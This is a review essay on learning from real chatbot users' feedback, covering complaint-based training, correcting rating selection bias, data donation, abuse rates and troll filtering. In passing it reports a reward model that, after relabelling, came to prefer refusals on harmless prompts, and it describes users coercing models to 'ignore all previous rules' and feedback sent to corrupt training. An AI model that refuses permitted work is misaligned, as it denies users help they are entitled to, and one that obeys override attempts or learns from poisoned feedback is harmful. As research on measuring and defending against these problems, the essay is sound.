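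MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench uses longer, more complex requests from real users. Using the user's complaint in training raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench. With conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it raised one model's MT-Bench score, made no real difference to the other's, and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Targeting replies that users had criticised also led to lower WildBench scores than choosing conversations at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

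### Newer evidence that complaints are useful

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that automatic judges have hidden the value of feedback. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and introduced four kinds of error, such as deleting an essential step or reversing a condition in code. Because they knew what was wrong with each of the 2,000 damaged answers, they could check whether a revision fixed it. They also tested 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations.

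| Model revising the answer | Introduced errors: fixed without feedback | With feedback | Real complaints: resolved without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model then judged which revision was better in cases where only the one with feedback had solved the problem. For real complaints, it chose the successful revision in just 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. In a separate analysis of the introduced errors, feedback led to more changes of substance. Revisions without feedback more often changed the style, which the stronger model seems to have favored.

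The results for introduced errors are convincing because the right answer was known, although the feedback was simulated and always accurate. The results for real complaints are weaker because a model graded whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, so a revision that simply obeyed a mistaken user would pass. Human checkers also agreed with the model's grades on real complaints only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 for introduced errors.

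The study also gives a rough idea of what a thumbs-down leaves out. Telling the models only that an answer was wrong, which is about all a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of errors fixed by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. Telling them how to fix the answer raised it by 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen.

Peng and colleagues used feedback differently, to train a reward model. They had a language model sort WildChat users' follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction and dropped the neutral ones, which left 186,000 examples on four levels: rejection, correction, engagement and clear satisfaction. For each reply, the reward model estimates the chance that the user's reaction would be above each of the lower three levels, and then calculates:

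score = 1 + P(above rejection) + P(above correction) + P(above engagement)

If the chances for the incomplete summary are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, it scores 2.3 out of 4.

On a hard test of choosing the correct reply despite distracting differences in style, the larger version scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a general test, it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. Peng and colleagues also used it to train a Llama model with eight billion parameters, whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. Scores rose on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so higher ratings from an automatic judge can't explain the whole gain. But there was almost no gain when they built the training pairs in advance from the original model's replies.

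Correcting a few wrong labels made a surprisingly large difference. The team corrected 572 examples, about 0.3% of the data, in which users had criticised a proper refusal. This raised the share of sensitive prompts on which the smaller reward model preferred the refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model favour refusals too often, and its preference for helpful answers to harmless prompts fell from 97% to 72%.

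### What might reconcile these studies

Some of the conflict comes from biased judges. Using data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues had a reward model choose between replies rewritten with and without the user's complaint. It preferred the reply that used the complaint in 19% of cases when given only the original request and 48% when also given the complaint. Shi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 often failed to favour replies that fitted the user's stated wishes until they gave it those wishes as a checklist.

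The lower scores on WildBench can't have come from a judge not knowing about the complaint, though, because the trained models were answering new questions that nobody had complained about. A more likely cause is how the team used the complaints. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, rewriting the recipe to be vegan helps that person. But training a model to give the vegan version in response to the original request teaches it to add conditions that nobody asked for. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model classified only 47.9% of real feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

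Peng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by not copying the complaint into the answer. The vegan's complaint would still count against a good recipe, but other people's reactions can outweigh it. Consistent with this, their reward models were better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

Complaints therefore seem most useful for fixing the current conversation and, when pooled across many people, for training a reward model. Using them to rewrite earlier replies is riskier. This is plausible but untested, because no team has compared these uses on the same conversations and asked the original users to judge the results.

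### Comparing ways to ask

| Form | Effort for the user | Do they know they are giving feedback? | How easily can they perform or steer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs buttons | One click | Yes | Easily; a false click costs nothing | Few people click, and the click gives no reason |
| Choice between two replies | Reading both | Yes | Easily, though hiding the models' names helps | Careless choices; both replies may be poor |
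| Free-text box | Writing an explanation | Yes | Fairly easily, but it takes more work | Very few people write, and many are vague |
| Messages in the conversation | None beyond the task | Often not | Less easily; a false complaint may spoil the next reply | The developer may misread them |
| Timing, mouse or eye movements | None | Only if the company tells them | With difficulty | Ambiguous and intrusive |

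Signals that users give without effort can add information. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to track where they looked as they read replies to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. But the workers had agreed to take part in a study, and an ordinary user might reasonably object to a chatbot that tracks their eyes. People who know about the camera may also read less naturally.

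Messages in the conversation have a different advantage. A user who rephrases a request is trying to get an answer, not to rate one, so they have less reason to be polite, impress anyone or try to influence the next model. They also have a reason not to pretend, because a false complaint about a good summary may lead to a worse one. The advantage is smaller for praise, because false praise carries little of that risk and some users praise a model to get it to ignore its limits. The advantage would also shrink if users learned that the company trains on their complaints and began to write them with that in mind.

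A developer who takes feedback from conversations has to guess what users meant, but could guess less by occasionally asking about an ambiguous message. For example, when a user repeats a request, the developer could show the new reply first and then ask whether the earlier one was wrong or the user just wanted another version. Asking a small random sample of these users would be enough to estimate how many repeats are complaints, without interrupting everyone else.

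## Checking whom the data represent and reweighting them

Even a developer who interprets every complaint correctly learns only about the people who used the feedback channel. WildChat, the free research chatbot that required no account, is a useful test case because researchers have compared its users with two other groups.

### How WildChat's users differ from other people's

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled 11,905 Copilot users from April to September 2024 and grouped them by how many days they had used it, from 1 to 10 days in the least active group to 26 or more in the most active. A language model labelled the aim and topic of each conversation.

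To compare the mixes, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and rises as they differ. WildChat's aims were 0.34 from those of the least active Copilot users and 0.26 from those of the most active. For topics, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. Some topics differed greatly:

| Topic | Copilot, least active | Copilot, most active | WildChat, least active |
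|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

A model trained on WildChat might therefore get better at scripts and stories but not at planning a trip. Light users probably won't come to use chatbots the way WildChat's users do, since Copilot's heaviest users were already different in their first conversations and individuals changed little over time.

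Copilot isn't a neutral standard, though, because it belonged to a search engine. Looking up simple facts made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the period, compared with 32% on WildChat. Some of the gap comes from the sites' different purposes.

For the second comparison, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 138,231 conversations from the donated ChatGPT histories of 300 people. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, and just 837 met the minimum set for the donors of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Even among 300 of those 837 users, conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6.0 for the donors.

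WildChat may resemble Copilot's heaviest users, even though most of its own users appear only once, because a programmer who uses ChatGPT every day might try WildChat a single time. Both studies had to count IP addresses as users, so one person may appear as several. Automated traffic probably adds to the 95%, because Hicke and Tomlinson traced a late surge in addresses to large numbers of prompts with identical templates. The first release of WildChat had about five conversations per address, and the larger release has 1.8.

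A few people can also contribute much of a dataset. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found fiction in more than a third of the English conversations in WildChat's first release, and heavy users account for much of it. One person requested more than 30 versions of a story about a news editor. If 30 other people had each asked one question about something else, fiction would make up about half of the conversations, but only one of the 31 people would have asked for it. A developer can cap how many conversations each user contributes, unless the channel is fully anonymous.

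### Who donates a chat history

Donated histories have a clear advantage in that people wrote the chats before anyone asked to study them, whereas WildChat's users knew researchers would share theirs. Karnam and colleagues also paid donors an extra dollar for the list of replies they had rated. Researchers could use such lists to compare the replies a person rated with those they didn't.

But donors choose to take part. Karnam and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a site where people are paid to participate in studies. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men, 30% paid for ChatGPT, and only four were 65 or older.

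Many people who are willing to donate their data never finish. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a study by Keusch and colleagues of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% said they would donate, but only a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of the whole group. People who trusted the researchers were more likely to agree and to finish. In *Assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data*, better-educated WhatsApp users were somewhat more likely to do both, while men and women hardly differed.

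Differences between donors and non-donors in age or education matter less than differences in what is being studied, and *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* points out that few studies have checked for the second kind. One that did found no difference in how often the two groups said they used Facebook. Another found that people who used social media more, were interested in politics or leaned left were more likely to donate.

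*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, about a fifth of whom donated chats. Donation was more common among people who had used the service for longer, disclosed more to it or were single, and less common among heavier users and those with higher well-being. Because donors disclosed more, a study that measured candour from donated chats would probably overestimate it. The researchers adjusted for this selection with a Heckman model, which first estimates who donates and then corrects the main result for the part of that choice linked to the outcome. The correction depends on modelling the choice to donate correctly.

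A better consent form may not change who donates. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), Swiss residents asked a chatbot about upcoming votes and then decided whether to donate their data. They saw a label describing how the data would be used, a dashboard for controlling it, both, or neither. The dashboard made people feel more in control, but neither feature significantly affected donation. Many participants saw donating as a way to support democracy, research or better AI tools, so a company asking for data for its own benefit might get a different result.

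### How rare ratings distort an average

The same problem arises within a single product because so few users click the rating buttons. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 replies and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate a reply 0.2% of the time and dissatisfied users 1% of the time, and everyone rates honestly. The developer sees 160 thumbs-up from the 80,000 good replies and 200 thumbs-down from the other 20,000, so the satisfaction rate appears to be 160/360, or 44%.

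Survey statisticians have a formula for this error, which Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit to Bethlehem:

bias = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

Here p is the probability that the user rates a reply, and y is 1 if the reply satisfied them and 0 if it didn't. The covariance, Cov(p, y), is mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y). The average rating is mean(p × y) / mean(p), and subtracting the true average, mean(y), gives the formula.

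In the example, mean(p) is 360/100,000, or 0.0036, and the mean of p × y is 160/100,000, or 0.0016. The product of the means is 0.0036 × 0.8, or 0.00288. The covariance is therefore −0.00128, and dividing it by 0.0036 gives a bias of −35.6 percentage points. Adding that to 80% gives the observed 44.4%.

Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. If a bigger button made everyone ten times as likely to click, the covariance and the mean would both rise tenfold, and measured satisfaction would still be 44%. The bias arises because dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click as satisfied ones. If the dissatisfied users' rate fell from 1% to 0.8%, perhaps because the company moved the button, measured satisfaction would rise to 50% with no improvement in the replies.

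### Dividing by the chance of a rating

A developer who knew both click rates could correct the bias. Each thumbs-up would represent 1/0.002, or 500, satisfied users, and each thumbs-down 1/0.01, or 100, dissatisfied ones. The 160 thumbs-up would then represent 160 × 500 = 80,000 satisfied users and the 200 thumbs-down 200 × 100 = 20,000 dissatisfied ones, for an estimate of 80% satisfied.

In practice the developer sees only the overall rate of 0.36%. Dividing by that gives every rating the same weight and leaves the result at 44%. To calculate separate rates, the developer would need to know how many users were satisfied, which is what it is trying to find out. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe this as having two equations and three unknowns. Every row below would produce about 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down:

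| Truly satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.17% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.32% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.25% |

The main difficulty is that the developer doesn't know how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click than satisfied ones, not that there are too few ratings. If the developer knew they were five times as likely, 360 ratings would already give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

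Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% satisfaction before correction and 83% after. The 83% is itself an estimate, so the example is better evidence of how much a correction can change the result than of how accurate the correction was.

They then tested corrections on public data where the answer was known. They treated 62.5% of the replies as satisfactory, based on scores from GPT-4, and simulated users who rated only some of them:

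| Method | Estimated satisfaction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26% | 36 |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 38% | 25 |
| Statistical model with rough assumptions about click rates | 55% | 8 |

The third method assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with wide margins around both figures. In the simulations, that ratio ranged from 1 to 10 with a middle value of about 3, so the assumption was roughly right. Even so, the 95% interval for satisfaction ran from 38% to 72%.

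For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the ratio by dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up, which is correct if half of the replies satisfy users. In the example above, that gives 200/160, or 1.25. Correcting the ratings with 1.25 gives 50% satisfaction, the same figure assumed in the estimate. A ratio of 2.5 gives 67%, and only the true ratio of 5 gives 80%. They argue that the method isn't circular because the margins are wide enough to cover a poor guess. That is a fair defence of the interval, but at 34 points wide, it can't be used to tell whether this month's model is better than last month's.

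### Asking people who didn't click

The most direct remedy is to choose unrated replies at random and ask the users who received them whether they helped. In the example, 99,640 replies have no rating. If the developer asked about 1,000 of them and everyone answered honestly, it would find about 80% were satisfactory, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

If 40% of the satisfied users and 50% of the dissatisfied ones answer, the result would be 76%. That is 4 points too low instead of 36, because dissatisfied users are now only 1.25 times as likely to answer as satisfied ones.

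The developer can also use the sample to estimate the missing click rates. If the sample indicates that about 80,000 replies were satisfactory, and 160 of those received a thumbs-up, the click rate for satisfactory replies is 0.2%. Until the interface changes, the developer can use such rates to weight the far more numerous ordinary ratings. It should estimate the rates separately for major tasks, since someone whose code crashes may be quicker to complain than someone who receives a dull poem.

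The developer needn't chase everyone who ignores the question. The US National Academies warn that extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may increase bias in some estimates, and cite research suggesting that they can also lower the quality of the answers. A user who clicks something just to stop the reminders is satisficing, giving an easy answer rather than a considered one. One short question and at most one reminder seems a sensible limit. In a temporary chat, the question has to appear before the user leaves, because the developer shouldn't keep the conversation just to ask about it later.

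### Weighting by known traits

An easier method, called post-stratification, reweights the ratings using what the developer already knows about all its users. Suppose coding makes up 20% of replies but 60% of ratings, and 90% of coding ratings are positive compared with 40% of the others. Then 70% of all ratings are positive. Weighting each group by its share of replies lowers this to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%, or 50%.

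Reweighting works if, within each group, people who rate are as satisfied as people who don't. Sverchkov observes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most survey adjustments make this kind of assumption, and that it often fails even after researchers account for known traits. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, weighting by topic cut the error from 2.5 points to 0.2 when response rates differed only by topic. When dissatisfied users within a topic could also be up to ten times as likely to respond, the error after weighting was still 25 points.

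Most logs already include topic, language and length of use, but usually not age, education or occupation. Asking users for those details would allow better weighting, but it would also make users easier to identify. They might then hold back the embarrassing questions that the developer most needs to see.

### Reward models that weight their training data

The methods so far correct an average. A reward model needs a correction for each reply, because it learns from individual judgments. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, propose one for feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. They estimate each reply's propensity, the probability that a user would give feedback on it, and use that to weight the reply in training. In its basic form, propensity weighting minimises

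loss = (1/N) × sum over rated replies of (prediction error / propensity)

where N counts all replies, rated or not. A rated reply with a propensity of 0.2% counts five times as much as one with a propensity of 1%.

CausalRM also adjusts the loss for mistaken feedback by modelling how the mistakes arise, much as a developer can correct for votes that a device flips at a known rate. Wang, Pan and colleagues report gains on two safety benchmarks, 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These gains are encouraging, but a safer chatbot is only indirect evidence that the weights removed the bias in who gave feedback.

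Propensity weighting is exact only if every reply has some chance of getting feedback, the estimated chances are right, and the model that estimates those chances has data on everything that affects both satisfaction and clicking. The last condition is doubtful for thumbs buttons, since people often click because they are dissatisfied. The correction for mistakes also requires a reasonable estimate of how often they occur.

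*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, ImplicitRM, for feedback that is only ever positive, such as copying a reply. A user copies a reply only if they like it and are inclined to copy it. A user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have liked it and just read it.

ImplicitRM estimates how likely a user is to like a reply and how likely a user who likes it is to copy it, then uses both probabilities to weigh the possible explanations for each uncopied reply. Suppose a reply has an 80% chance of being liked, and a user who likes it has a 10% chance of copying it. Out of 100 such replies, on average 92 would go uncopied, and users would have liked 72 of those. The reward model therefore treats an uncopied reply of this kind as 78% likely to have pleased the user, instead of counting it as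 a failure.

The team tested this on three datasets with known preferences by hiding most of the labels, as if users had rarely acted. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Basic propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

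Basic weighting did worse than no correction on one dataset and barely helped on the others, probably because it still treated every uncopied reply as disliked. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when few satisfied users acted, which is usual in real products.

However, the mathematical guarantee for ImplicitRM applies only if its estimated probabilities are correct, which can't be checked from copying data alone. A reply that people copy 8% of the time might please 80% of users, a tenth of whom copy it, or please 10%, four fifths of whom copy it. The same ambiguity arises with thumbs buttons. Asking some users whether they liked replies they didn't copy would help to resolve it. The method also counts every copy as approval, even when someone copies a bad answer to show a colleague.

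### What weighting can't repair

Weighting relies on honest ratings and can magnify the effect of dishonest ones. In the example of 100,000 replies, suppose 40 of the 200 dissatisfied raters click thumbs-up to be polite. The developer sees 200 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down. With the correct weights of 500 for thumbs-up and 100 for thumbs-down, estimated satisfaction is 100,000/116,000, or 86%. Each polite click gets the weight meant for a satisfied user who rarely rates, so 40 false ratings push the estimate 6 points too high. A more private or better-worded question might prevent those clicks, but weighting based on who responds can't distinguish them from honest ratings.

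Reweighting can't correct for people who never use the channel, because it divides by the probability of giving feedback, which is zero for them. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić et al., 2025) cites a June 2025 survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. The share has probably fallen since. Hiring annotators online reaches few non-users, since only 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used a chat model.

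The two figures measure slightly different things, but comparing them gives a rough idea of the weights needed. To make a panel of crowdworkers match the public, a developer would have to count each non-user about 37 times as heavily as each user. A few unusual non-users could then decide the result. Crowdworkers who avoid chatbots may also have little in common with people who find most new technology difficult.

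Zhou and colleagues surveyed 136 people who rarely or never used chat models and 94 regular users. The first group was more than four times as likely to name physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to name caring for others. This small online survey can't establish what non-users in general want, but it suggests that their needs differ in kind from what current users ask for.

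Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A company measuring its customers' satisfaction can leave out non-users. One that wants to serve the wider public could give more weight to the few users who resemble non-users, but it would be guessing that the two groups want the same things. Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chat models, and many were interested but had found the technology hard to learn. One described scheduling as "a huge nightmare" and wanted a chatbot that could find a time for pupils from two school grades to meet.

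## Measuring abuse and filtering it

People who rarely use a chatbot leave too little trace in its data, but a few hostile or mischievous users can leave too much. Researchers often report such behaviour as a single rate of "toxicity" or "abuse", which can mix three different things:

- Mistreatment of the assistant: insults, threats or coercion aimed at the chatbot.
- Requests for harmful or sexual content: the user wants the text, and may ask for it politely.
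- Feedback meant to corrupt training: ratings or messages that someone sends to make the next model worse, or to bend it to their own ends.

Corrupt feedback is false evidence about what the person wanted, and it can look polite. Software that detects rude words would miss a thumbs-up on a bad answer, for example. A user who calls a chatbot useless because it left out a contract's termination clause is probably giving sincere feedback. Thanking the chatbot for an explicit story is sincere too, whether or not the developer wants to provide such stories.

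### An audit of LMSYS-Chat-1M

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with two detectors. One was a list of text patterns for eight kinds of hostility, including insults, threats and attempts to make the model drop its rules. The other was the dataset's included labels from OpenAI's moderation software, which mark harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

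At least one detector flagged 4.96% of the 1.5 million user messages. That share is far too broad to be a rate of mistreatment, because it includes every sexual or violent message the moderation software caught. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept only the harassment and hate labels from that software, which lowered the flagged share to 3.00%. They then had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages. The last column below is the number of messages multiplied by the share the model confirmed.

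| Detector that flagged the message | Messages | Share confirmed | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list alone | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Moderation labels alone | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Total | 44,999 | 29.9% | 13,470 |

The total is 0.90% of all user messages, with a 95% interval from 0.82% to 0.99%.

The detectors agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.12), mainly because they target different things. The moderation software misses an instruction to ignore all previous rules because the instruction is coercive but not toxic. The pattern list usually misses requests for racist jokes, which are toxic but attack a third party.

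The 0.90% figure includes more than insults. After correction, attempts to override the model's rules make up about 0.35% of messages and sexual demands about 0.32%. Many of the sexual demands are requests for content, and leaving them all out would lower the total to roughly 0.6%. Multiplying the raw rates for profanity, insults and threats by the share that the judge confirmed gives about 0.13%, or one message in 800.

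The detectors also miss some mistreatment. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 cases, all involving sexual or role-play pressure or solicitation rather than insults or threats. The 29 messages came from one part of the dataset, so they can't support an estimate of how many cases were missed overall. If the same rate held throughout the dataset, though, the missed cases would far outnumber the 13,470 in the table. The estimate of 0.90% is therefore much more uncertain than its narrow interval implies.

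### Why some models receive more abuse

Across the 24 models with enough data, the share of conversations with a user message flagged for harassment or hate ranged 13-fold, from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the difference was there before the model had replied, so most of it was not caused by poor replies provoking users.

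The flagged share of users' opening messages varied 36-fold between models, from 0.20% to 7.03%. In messages that followed a reply, it varied about 7-fold, from 0.34% to 2.26%. Some of the spread in opening messages came from people pasting the same prompt repeatedly, but it was still 15-fold without the duplicates. Users write opening messages before the model has replied, so this spread mostly reflects which users and prepared prompts each model attracts.

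This result has two limitations. First, the dataset doesn't mark which conversations came from blind comparisons, where visitors couldn't choose the model, so it is hard to tell how the sorting happened. Second, the 13-fold figure relies on the moderation labels, and across the rows of the table above, only about 13% of messages labeled as harassment or hate were aimed at the assistant. The spread therefore mainly reflects who asks for hateful text, and only to a small extent who insults the chatbot.

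Some hostility develops during the conversation. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the pattern list flagged profanity, insults, threats or hate in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Attempts to coerce the model were most common at the start, which suggests that people had prepared them beforehand. Hostile messages were also more common after the model apologised (3.16%) than after other replies (1.66%). The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers accounted for whether the user was already hostile.

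These rates are uncorrected and the study is observational, so it can't show that apologies annoy people. But in more than half of the genuine apologies the team sampled, the model gave no real answer. A user who swears at that point may be complaining about the missing answer, and a developer who deletes hostile messages would delete that complaint too.

### Comparing rates between channels

The published rates for different channels are not directly comparable because their definitions differ. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for American adults in August 2022.

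| Channel | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 10.46% of user messages | Text that at least one of two toxicity classifiers flags |
| WildChat | 6.05% of user messages | Text that OpenAI's moderation software flags |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% of user messages | The same, in a random sample of 1,000 conversations |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.4% of conversations | At least one flagged message, from the user or the model |
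| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | 0.90% of user messages | Mistreatment, corrected for false alarms |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% of user messages | Text that OpenAI's moderation software flags |
| Grok on X | 0.4% of prompts | Prompts whose main purpose is hostile, abusive or threatening |
| BlenderBot 3 | 10.3% of user messages | Messages that crowdworkers call inappropriate |

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both let people chat without an account, but the same software flagged about twice as many messages in WildChat. Their identity rules can't explain that difference, so ranking the datasets by privacy wouldn't show that people behave worst where nobody knows them.

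WildChat has more sexual content than LMSYS-Chat-1M, but apparently a smaller share of messages with harassment or hate. According to the moderation software, 88.5% of WildChat's toxic user messages are sexual. Zhao and colleagues report harassment in 0.70% of WildChat's user messages and hate in 0.14%, so at most 0.84% contain either. Zeng and colleagues found one or the other in 1.10% of English messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

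A rate per message is also a poor measure of how many people are responsible. One prompt for getting explicit stories out of the model appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users.

Grok's rate is low partly because Bobek and colleagues gave each prompt a single purpose, so a rude demand for a fact-check could count as verification rather than harassment. Their examples of harassment include insults to other people as well as to Grok. Deleted posts are missing from the data, and X may have removed some of the worst ones. ShareGPT's rate is low at least partly because users chose which chats to post.

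BlenderBot 3 has a high rate of abuse, but it was built for casual conversation, and many people came to see what they could make it say. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so one flagged message is enough in any conversation with fewer than 20. Crowdworkers judged 23.0% of user messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the others.

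Classifiers also miss harmful text, as Zheng and colleagues found when they read conversations that OpenAI's software had not flagged. A fair comparison would need to use the same definition and judge for every channel, and account for messages that moderators had already removed.

### Does anonymity cause abuse?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that WildChat's anonymity attracted toxic use, but they didn't test this. Websites that changed their identity rules provide better evidence, although it concerns how people treat each other rather than how they treat AI.

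In 2007, South Korea began to require large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, though people could still use a pseudonym in public. The Korea Communications Commission reported that malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% over the following year. Other changes may have affected those figures, but the drop should have been larger if anonymity to the site was the main cause of abuse. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of a Korean web portal and its sister social network. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

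Evidence from news sites is more mixed. *Virtuous or Vitriolic* (Santana, 2014) compared comments about immigration on newspaper sites that allowed anonymity and sites that didn't. About 53% of comments were uncivil on the anonymous sites and 29% on the others. The newspapers also had different readers, so the anonymity rule may explain only part of the gap.

*Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2021) instead followed one site, the Huffington Post, as its rules changed. At first, anyone could easily open a new account under another name. The site then made people verify their accounts but let them keep a pseudonym, and later moved to comments under Facebook names. The researchers treated words that people use to give reasons and qualify claims as a sign of careful argument. By this measure, comments were best under the lasting pseudonyms and got worse after the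 switch to real names. The move to Facebook also changed the comment system and probably the commenters, so names may not have caused the decline. But the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from one lasting account, which makes a ban or a bad reputation hard to escape.

Some people post aggressive comments under their own names. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website where people could hide their names. Those who showed their names were more aggressive than those who hid them. Rost, Stahel and Frey's explanation is that people who attack a public figure for breaking a social norm think they are doing something admirable, so they have no reason to hide and may want the credit. The commenters chose whether to be anonymous, so the study doesn't show that requiring names would make anyone more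 aggressive.

This research gives little support to the idea that anonymity is the main cause of abuse. Anonymity may matter more for requests that embarrass people. Someone who insults a politician through Grok may be proud of it, but someone who wants an explicit story probably isn't, so a site without accounts suits them. Much of the "toxicity" in WildChat could therefore be candid requests for things people usually hide wanting. A developer may still have its model refuse these requests, but requiring accounts would probably move many of them elsewhere without changing what people want.

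### Learning from helpful users despite trolls

Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016 over its racist posts, is the best-known warning about learning from the public. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, so the episode is weaker evidence about training on feedback than its reputation suggests. Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had been running without a comparable scandal, which shows how much trolling can differ between places.

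Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to learn from honest users when trolls are present. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by about 20 simulated users. Half of the users were helpers, who gave every message the correct label, and the rest were various kinds of trolls.

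To apply the filters, the developer first splits the training data into several parts. For each part, the developer trains a model on the other parts and uses it to predict that part's labels. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious. The developer can then remove individual suspicious labels, all labels from users who have too many suspicious ones, or both.

A softer method gives each label a score:

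score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and α sets how much that label counts relative to the user's other labels. If α is 0.5 and a label has a trust of 0.6, the score is 0.75 when the user's other labels average 0.9. When they average 0.2, the score is 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the label.

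The table shows how often the final model was wrong on clean test data, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Each column has a different kind of troll:

| Method | Reverses most labels | Often labels at random | Marks everything safe | Sends only disguised abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
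| Remove both | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Softer score | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked best overall. Discarding all of a suspicious user's labels was often too harsh by itself because many trolls also gave some correct ones. When there were no trolls, the error rate was 4% without a filter and between 4% and 6% with these methods.

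Every method in the table made things worse against trolls who sent only disguised abuse and marked it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Hand-labelled examples of subtle abuse would give the filter a reference point that trolls can't influence.

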